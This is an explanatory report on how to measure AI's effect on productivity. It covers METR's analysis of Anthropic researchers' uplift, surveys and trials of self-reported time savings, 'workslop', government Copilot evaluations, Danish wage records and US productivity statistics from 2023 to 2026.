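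According to Windfall Trust, Whitfill did something similar with software. He started making personal apps once a Claude model could build a working one from a single request. The apps would have taken months to build by hand, but he had done almost no personal programming before, so they can't have been worth months of his time.

The METR economists put limits on the gain in such cases:

time saved per task × old number of tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ time saved per task × new number of tasks

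Suppose a person builds five apps with AI, each taking two hours instead of 100, and would have built none without it. The gain, measured in hours, is at least 98 × 0, or nothing, and at most 98 × 5, or 490 hours. If the person would have built one more app for every 20-hour drop in the time an app takes, the gain would be about half the upper limit. If they would have built none until an app took almost no time, as Cunningham and Whitfill suspect is common, the gain would be close to nothing. A record of time saved can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't show how many apps the person would have built if each had taken some time between two and 100 hours.

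Even a small number of Cadillac tasks can account for most of the uplift on new tasks. In an example from METR, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 156 ÷ 40, or 3.9 times. If the website is worth as much to her as six hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 42 hours of ordinary work, and the uplift in value is 5 percent.

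However, some work that people never did before is very valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in its service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not considered the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time, so if it judged correctly, they were worth at most four years, though they may still have been worth months. The company also says its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had long put off, and some of this is probably closer in value to the academic's website.

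### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much more valuable Anthropic's researchers would be if they wrote eight times as much code. He treats their output as a combination of code and everything else they do, such as planning experiments, thinking and writing:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and with β at one half it gives the same result as METR's formula for documents and pull requests. Kwa assumes that β was one half and that AI does not help with the other work. Output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This is an uplift in value, meaning AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times faster at everything.

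The estimate is sensitive to the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Output would rise by a factor of 1.9 if the share were 30 percent, 2 if it were one third, and 4.3 if it were 70 percent. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and he says that a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

The estimate depends much less on how easily researchers can replace other work with code. Kwa tested this with a more general formula and different values for the elasticity of substitution, the measure Demirer and colleagues used.

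| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster researchers must be at coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else. They can then write eight times as much code only if AI has made them extremely fast at it. If the elasticity is high, they move most of their time into coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code rises about 7.4 times, so the result is stable partly by luck.

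In Kwa's model, the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub would mean that Anthropic's researchers had become more than 250 times faster at coding and now spent very little time on it, which is hard to believe. That elasticity may not apply here, because the two models differ and Anthropic's staff may be able to use extra code better than most developers. Or much of the extra code may not be equivalent to the old code, in which case the calculation should not start from an eightfold rise.

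Kwa considers several reasons why the uplift in value might be smaller, including that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. When he splits code into these two types and assumes that important code benefits much less, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI. With so few developers, the true figure could have been between 1.2 and 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the square root of 4.4 is 2.1. Combining this adjustment with the split between important and unimportant code gives Kwa a range of 1.84 to 2.08.

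He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the next quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, and newer models do not seem to write much longer code than older ones, so the later growth must come mostly from something else.

Part of the rise could be code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to make a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, a web page for watching long-running agents, and a complete second version of a statistical analysis for one check. These Cadillac tasks are worth something, since people chose to spend time on them. If AI makes such a task 25 times faster, and a person still prefers it to writing important code by hand, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as important code that would have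 taken as long by hand. But this minimum is very low, and it assumes that people choose well. Kwa concedes that researchers can enjoy writing code with AI so much that they do too much of it.

The table shows how the basic estimate changes with these discounts. It keeps the assumption that half of the time went on coding.

| Assumption about the extra code | Equivalent amount of old code | Uplift in value |
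|---|---|---|
| Every line is as good as before | 8 times | 2.8 |
| Code is 1.83 times as long for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| Half of the code is worthless | 4 times | 2.0 |
| Code is 1.5 times as long, and half of it is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 |

The last row roughly follows an objection from Nate Rush, another METR researcher. Rush thinks a twofold uplift is plausible for an individual researcher. But he also thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure, and that fairly modest discounts would undo the argument. Kwa says others at METR also disagree with him.

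Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the value of researchers' work, and gives 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Kwa argues that the uplift could be below two only if the discounts were very large and AI helped little outside coding. If AI made the other work just 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The point about other work is fairly strong, because researchers plainly use AI to read, analyse data and plan. But each discount Kwa considers is plausible by itself, and the estimate is close enough to two that a couple of moderate discounts would bring it below.

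### From researchers to research

A researcher uplift of 2.5 does not contradict Anthropic's estimate that its progress is less than twice as fast. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety:

speed of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

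Anthropic must be using a formula that gives researchers much less weight than Greenblatt's does. Under Greenblatt's formula, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic said that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40. If its formula has the same form, the exponent on researcher uplift is about 0.19 instead of 0.55, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 30 percent. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell which exponent is closer to the truth. The choice of exponent affects the answer more than the dispute about code quality does.

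Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling each year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year even if nobody works any faster. This is why Anthropic's threshold concerns only the acceleration it can attribute to AI.

### How well people judge their own speed

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from asking its staff. METR has compared such estimates with measured times and found the estimates badly wrong. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had sped them up by 20 percent, but it had caused the 19 percent slowdown mentioned earlier, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

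The slowdown result is now dated, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and actual effects is still a reason to doubt surveys, including those about newer models.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically significant, and both probably underestimated the time saved, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because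 they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes but makes no difference to the rest. AI reduces the total from 10 hours to 7, or by 30 percent. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI reduces their total from 7 hours to 6.25, or by 11 percent.

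Developers in the trial who ran several agents at once also could not say how long each task had taken, and the quality of some developers' work depended on whether they had AI. METR therefore regards the new figures as very weak evidence of the size of the gain. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but bases this mostly on conversations with them.

METR went back to asking people in its next study, but tried to ask better questions. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. One question was about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI). Three others were about value, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.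 On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

Cadillac tasks would lead us to expect a lower figure for value than for speed, and METR was surprised that the gap was not wider. People may find it hard to think about value and just lower their answer on speed a little. Two of the value questions were meant to produce equivalent answers but did not.

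Several findings suggest that even the value figures are too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least ten times on two or more value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also far from random, as only about 2 percent of the people METR e-mailed took part, and they may have had stronger views about AI than most.

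Anthropic's own polls have had similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended larger samples, clearer questions and more detailed answer options. In an April system card survey, one of 18 participants thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with them would lower this number.

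METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their answers closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value. Anthropic did ask the 130 staff it surveyed about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. But such a project can include many new tasks, such as extra charts and tests, that nobody would have done by hand. METR said in the September card that it suspected the fourfold figure was too high.

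If Anthropic's staff exaggerated value in the same proportion as METR's respondents, their fourfold figure would correspond to an uplift in value of 1.9 to 2.7 times. This range is close to Kwa's, which he estimated from lines of code rather than from people's opinions of their own speed. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods assume that researchers spend their time on what is most valuable. If AI has made them worse at that, both estimates are too high.

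METR advises AI companies to ask managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking people about the value of their own. Managers may be less impressed by how quickly the work was done. They would still have to judge what it was worth, and the value of research can take years to become clear.

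## Reports, slides and e-mail written with AI

Programmers can run automatic tests on AI-written code before a colleague sees it, but reports, slides and e-mails have no such tests, so a poor one wastes its readers' time. Most of these documents stay inside the organisation and have no price, so the accounts don't record the time that writers save or readers lose.

In 2025 researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-made work that looks finished but has too little substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it.

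### The survey that named workslop

The researchers surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and each instance had taken them an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. At the respondents' average pay, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* extends this figure to a company with 10,000 staff:

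10,000 staff × 40 percent affected × $186 a month × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million a year

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million and calls it a minimum, because the figure leaves out damaged trust and staff turnover. BetterUp also advertises its coaching platform as a remedy in the same document, so it benefits from a high estimate.

*Workslop*, an academic paper on what appears to be the same survey, uses 962 responses. It reports that 38 percent of workers received workslop and that each of them lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. The average across all workers is 1.3 hours a month, or a little under 1 percent of working time.

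Even that figure overstates what AI added. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the nearly two hours were only about 20 minutes more than the recipient would have spent if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about $32 of the $186 and about $1.5 million of the $9 million. These smaller figures assume that the sender would have written the document anyway. If the document exists only because AI made it easy to produce, the whole two hours are extra work, and the survey does not show how often that happens.

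The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Among people who used AI at work, 18 percent admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality", but BetterUp also reports that 53 percent of employees admit to sending workslop at least some of the time. In a later international study, about 66 percent of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026). The higher figure could mean that the problem has grown since 2025, or only that the researchers asked a broader question.

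People were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, or worked for an employer that encouraged it. Shopify, an e-commerce company, said publicly in 2025 that it expected all its staff to use AI. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that unreviewed AI output was creating work for co-workers.

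### A ledger for one document

Suppose an employee uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of two. The report is longer than it needs to be and contains a doubtful figure, so each of five colleagues spends an extra 15 minutes on it. The writer saves 60 minutes but the readers lose 75, so the organisation loses 15 minutes overall.

net saving = writer's saving − number of readers × extra time per reader

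| Minutes saved or lost | Writer | Readers | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked report, two readers | +60 | −30 | +30 |
| Unchecked report, five readers | +60 | −75 | −15 |
| Unchecked report, 20 readers | +60 | −300 | −240 |
| Writer spends 15 minutes checking it first, five readers | +45 | 0 | +45 |

If each reader spends an extra 15 minutes, the organisation breaks even at four readers. If the writer spends 15 minutes removing the padding and correcting the figure, five people don't each have to do it, and the organisation keeps most of the time saved.

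The organisation loses more money if the readers earn more than the writer. If the writer costs $40 an hour and the readers cost $80, the organisation saves $40 on an hour of the writer's time and loses $100 on 75 minutes of the readers' time.

The writer's time log would show an hour saved in each of the first three rows. If the writer used that hour to produce a second report, counted output would double, and the five colleagues would have two padded reports to read instead of one.

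AI-written reports sometimes come from outside the reader's workplace. Doctors and other health care providers told the researchers that patients were sending them long ones that diagnosed illnesses from fitness tracker data without a real medical basis.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 Microsoft employees and a survey of 1,534 more. One survey question asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. Of those whose answers the researchers analysed, 63.6 percent expected the sender to read and check the work before sending it. In a theme the paper calls "Your saving is the reader's bill", 18.9 percent, some of them the same people, objected to senders who passed on unnecessary length or skipped checks. One respondent described a colleague who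 used AI to summarise the respondent's own document and then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

The question invited complaints, and all the respondents worked for one company, so the study shows what annoys readers but not how much time they lose. It does report that when senders don't say how they used AI, readers search the text for signs that a person has checked it, which is work the ledger omits. Some senders then try to supply those signs. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an interview study, describes a worker who spends time editing AI-written reports and makes them worse by inserting a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a person wrote them.

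### Government trials of office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and other office programs. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 12 public bodies gave licences to 20,000 staff, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, examined its estimates more closely. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70 percent of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Of the users, 32 percent returned a diary covering one week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

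The evaluators then made two corrections. They counted the time spent as a loss if the user had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

| Average hours saved per task | As users reported | Counting unused output as a loss | Counting unused output and extra tasks as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
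| Writing an e-mail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The department recommends the last column, but that column assigns no value to extra tasks, while the middle column values each one at the full time it would have taken by hand. As with METR's Cadillac tasks, the true gain probably lies between the two, which for editing documents means between 0.4 and 1.6 hours.

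Evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and scored the results out of 5. Summarising reports took 12½ minutes with Copilot and 41½ without, and the Copilot summaries were more accurate and scored higher for quality (4 against 3). E-mails took about the same time with Copilot but scored 4.7 against 3.5. Slides took 11 minutes instead of 18½, but scored 1.5 for accuracy against 5. If five viewers each lost two minutes to the mistakes, that would cancel the time saved. Data analysis in Excel was both slower and worse with Copilot. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, and their skills may have differed, but the results suggest that the net gain depends heavily on the type of document.

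The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it collected little data on the question. Six colleagues without licences said they had not noticed licence holders becoming more productive.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff without licences, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. Users saved an estimated 19 minutes a day on eight routine tasks, about 4 percent of a working day. They also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But managers and colleagues had helped choose who got a licence, nobody had measured either group before the trial, and the quality ratings were self-assessments.

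### Randomised studies in firms

Microsoft ran a larger experiment with 66 big companies between September 2023 and October 2024. The companies gave Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, and the researchers used records from the software instead of asking people how much time they had saved. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on e-mail, or 31 percent less. They finished documents moderately faster and spent about as long in meetings as before.

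People given a licence, whether or not they used it, spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail. This smaller figure is more reliable because it compares the randomly chosen groups as a whole, while regular users may differ from the rest. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), only 38 percent of licence holders used the tool in an average week, and the rate ranged from 9 percent at one firm to 75 percent at another.

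E-mail time includes reading, so AI can also help the reader, for example by summarising a long exchange. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether people understood their e-mail as well as before. They say meetings did not change because a worker has to agree with colleagues before changing a meeting, but can answer e-mail differently without asking anyone.

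*Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) summarises two other experiments, which measured quality as well as speed. In the first, customer support agents with an AI assistant were 15 percent more productive on average, with the least skilled gaining up to 36 percent and the most experienced almost nothing. In the second, management consultants did better with AI on tasks it could handle, but on a task beyond its abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without it. That experiment dates from 2023 and AI can handle many more tasks now, but a consultant who can't tell when the AI is wrong will still pass the error on to a client.

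Some groups benefited in ways that averages don't show. In the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, and an employee with dyslexia said it had given them more confidence in writing reports. An employee who spoke English as a second language reported writing more clearly and professionally, and had become more ambitious about their career. Clearer writing also saves readers time, so AI can benefit readers as well as writers.

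### Danish records of pay and hours

If AI were saving office workers a lot of time, their hours or pay might change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such changes in Denmark, where they could link survey answers to government records. About 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces reported in late 2024 whether they used AI chatbots. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including office clerks, lawyers, journalists, accountants and teachers.

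Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9 percent where employers encouraged their use, but they already did before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' pay and hours changed after that. The difference was almost exactly zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They found no effect even among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

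The 2025 version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, ruled out effects on pay above 1 percent. It put the average time saving at 3 percent, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. If employers had passed on the whole 3 percent in higher pay, it would have shown up in either version.

The records do not show what people produced, because the firms' financial data ended in 2022. Staff could have been doing 3 percent more work in the same hours for the same pay. The pay records end in December 2024, before much stronger models came out. Users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few people moved to affect the average.

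### Where the saved time went

In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent some of the saved time on other tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. If the other tasks were useful, doing them was a real gain that would not appear in records of hours worked.

Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 percent where employers had promoted them. Roughly 35 percent of the new AI-related work consisted of checking quality or compliance with rules. The survey, which was representative, also found that AI created work for people who received what others had produced with it. Some people who had never used a chatbot had new tasks, including 10 percent of teachers who did not use one,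 mostly because they had to deal with their students' use of AI.

Companies that sell office software have produced larger estimates of rework. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, found that longer reviews of AI output offset much of the time employees said they saved, according to Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox*. Zapier, which sells automation tools, surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who used AI at work. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reported that 58 percent spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92 percent said that AI made them more productive. Both answers can be true, since a person who saves eight hours and spends four and a half on repairs still saves time. But the respondents' answers did not include repairs they left to others.

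Checking is also hard to finish. Karen Feigh, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how people work with machines, says that writers usually know when a document is good enough, but someone checking an AI draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, concluded from this that AI is more trouble than it is worth, which goes well beyond the evidence. In the randomised trial, people with a licence spent less time on e-mail, despite any checking they did.

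Employers may also expect more work in the time AI saves. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Higher expectations could lead to longer days, but recorded hours in Denmark did not rise. Those records could miss unpaid evening work, and Roach made the same complaint about work done on laptops in the 1990s.

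### Managers and their staff

The American survey also found that time savings were very uneven. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but half of all hours saved went to 8 percent of workers. Savings rose steeply with seniority, education and income. This is consistent with the finding that the least skilled support agents gained most, because those agents all did the same job, while the survey compares people in different jobs. Lazer and colleagues recruited respondents online rather than by random sampling, and all the savings are workers' own estimates.

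The consulting firm Section had found a similar gap between executives and other staff, and the gap seems to have lasted. Cawley (2026) reported in December, in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, that most ordinary workers did not share their bosses' experience.

The ledger offers one explanation. If a manager sends an unchecked AI-written plan to five members of staff, the manager saves an hour and each of the others loses 15 minutes. A survey of all six would accurately find one person who gained a lot and five who lost a little. But this can explain only part of the gap, because Platformer reports that about 40 percent of workslop came from peers and at least 16 percent from superiors.

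Managers may also do more of the work that AI speeds up most, such as drafting and summarising, and they may be more eager to use it. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Platformer that many workers worry about their jobs and see little to gain from AI, and that she would not be surprised if this difference in motivation led to different results.

Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees were exaggerating to their managers how much AI had helped them. If they do this at work but answer anonymous surveys more frankly, managers will think their teams have gained more than the teams themselves do.

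Executives see smaller gains when they look at the whole company. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Only 12 percent said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56 percent said their company had gained nothing from it.

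## United States productivity statistics, 2023 to 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Real output grew 2.6 percent and hours worked grew 0.2 percent. Since late 2019 output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so productivity growth has returned to its normal pace after an unusually weak period. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the faster growth.

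Single quarters are poor evidence either way. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, and 4.9 percent in the third, the fastest since 2020. BLS first estimated these rates at 0.8 and 3.6 percent. It also raised its preliminary figure for growth over the year, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Estimates of hours worked are also subject to revision. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its estimates for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. This revision and a strong fourth quarter raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. According to the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, measured hours are too low and measured productivity is too high if the data BLS uses to correct its employment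 estimates leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If 1 percent of hours were missed this way in a single year, measured productivity growth would be one percentage point too high that year.

### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity growth has also sped up, though by less. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures for private nonfarm businesses.

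| Growth, percent a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The difference comes from extra capital per hour worked, which contributed 0.9 points in 2025, and from changes in workers' education and experience, which contributed 0.4. Small discrepancies are due to rounding. Total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point acceleration in output per hour since the 2010s.

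Total factor productivity growth almost halved in 2025, while more firms were adopting AI. The 2025 figure is preliminary because BLS bases it on six broad types of capital and later replaces it with one based on 90 types. Growth adjusted for how intensively firms use labor and capital was even weaker, at 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

### Producing the same with fewer hours

Suppose a firm kept all its staff through a slump, and they now work 1,000 hours a week on jobs that need only 900. If the firm cuts back to 900 hours and output stays the same, output per hour rises 11 percent, although nobody has better tools or methods. If labour makes up two-thirds of costs, measured total factor productivity rises about 7 percent, because the formula accounts for the fall in hours but not for staff working harder in each hour. A measure adjusted for how hard people work would show no gain.

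Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks this is most of what has happened. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he compares the years since 2022 with 2013 to 2019. Annual growth in output per hour rose from 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Output grew at about the same pace as before, but annual growth in labour was about 1.3 percentage points lower, enough to explain the whole improvement in total factor productivity. Capital also grew more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale labour-saving investment unless much of that investment is missing from the accounts.

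During the internet boom, from 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. Luck thinks the recent figures look more like the recovery after 2009, when firms raised output per hour mainly by employing fewer people.

He then tested the two explanations against each other across industries. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut labour growth after 2022 or which became more productive faster. Labour growth slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021, even when he included AI exposure in the same regression.

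This is good evidence that AI did not start the acceleration. It is weaker evidence about the past two years, because the detailed industry figures stop in 2024, before firms used coding agents widely. Shedding surplus staff also raises productivity only once, so growth should then fade, yet output per hour grew as fast in the year to the third quarter of 2026 as it had on average since 2022. It jumped 4.9 percent in that quarter because output rose while hours were unchanged, as in the 1990s. Over the full year, however, output grew 2.6 percent, close to its average since 2019, so Luck's comparison with 2009 still has some merit.

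The answer matters for public borrowing. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, assumed for the first time that AI would raise productivity growth. It estimates that each 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth changes the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion. Luck estimates that borrowing would be $2.2 trillion higher if the whole gain from slower growth in hours disappeared.

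### Industries that use more AI

Chad Syverson, who had tested whether mismeasurement explained the productivity slowdown after 2004, examined AI's contribution in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation. If AI is raising productivity, sectors that use it more should have improved more. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in this contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms, weighted by employment, that told the Census Bureau in 2025 that they used AI.

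Sectors that used more AI had larger increases in productivity growth, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity accelerated a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient observation from such a small sample is dangerous.

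Even a strong link would have been hard to interpret, because about half of the later period came before ChatGPT, and the sectors that use AI most, such as information, finance and professional services, were also best able to move to remote work and online sales during the pandemic. Syverson notes that productivity began to accelerate when AI investment was still small, and that the timing better fits a rise in new businesses and job changes. AI may still have kept the acceleration going. Growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 would make income per person about 7 percent higher after ten years.

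The information sector has the clearest gains. Since generative AI appeared, its productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector includes data-centre operators as well as software publishers, and a hosting company that fills a new building with servers raises its output per hour even if its staff work as before.

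The national accounts have no line for AI, so BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) inferred its use statistically in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs that industries needed. The results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, so they are a weak basis for attributing national growth to AI.

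### What executives report

Company managers can see changes that don't show up in industry averages. Economists at the St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls by 5,198 listed American firms between 2000 and 2025. They extracted every sentence with a word such as "efficiency" and used a small language model to discard the irrelevant ones. The model then labelled each of the roughly 911,000 remaining sentences by whether it mentioned AI, whether it described productivity as rising and whether the change had already happened.

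By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of sentences on productivity mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95 percent of the AI sentences referred to future gains, a share that changed little between 2023 and 2025, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. At those rates, about one productivity sentence in 130 at the end of 2025 described a gain from AI that firms had already made. Executives want to impress investors, so they would probably have mentioned large gains if they had them. Claims about future gains are also harder to disprove than claims about last quarter's.

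Surveys that promise anonymity give similar results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output rising 0.8 percent and employment falling 0.7 percent. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people.

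Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at American firms between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives thought that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the gain in revenue per employee:

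gain in revenue per employee ≈ growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI

The executives' other answers implied a productivity gain of only about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Their own impression of the gain was two to four times as large. Very little of the implied gain came from buying more equipment, since many firms, especially small ones, pay for AI by subscription.

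Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is mainly due to delay. A team that finishes its work sooner may not bring in more sales until the following year, and customers may not yet pay for better quality. Executives may also judge AI by the speed of individual tasks, a mistake METR found among programmers. Or firms may have passed some of the gain on to customers through lower prices, and revenue per employee doesn't capture that part.

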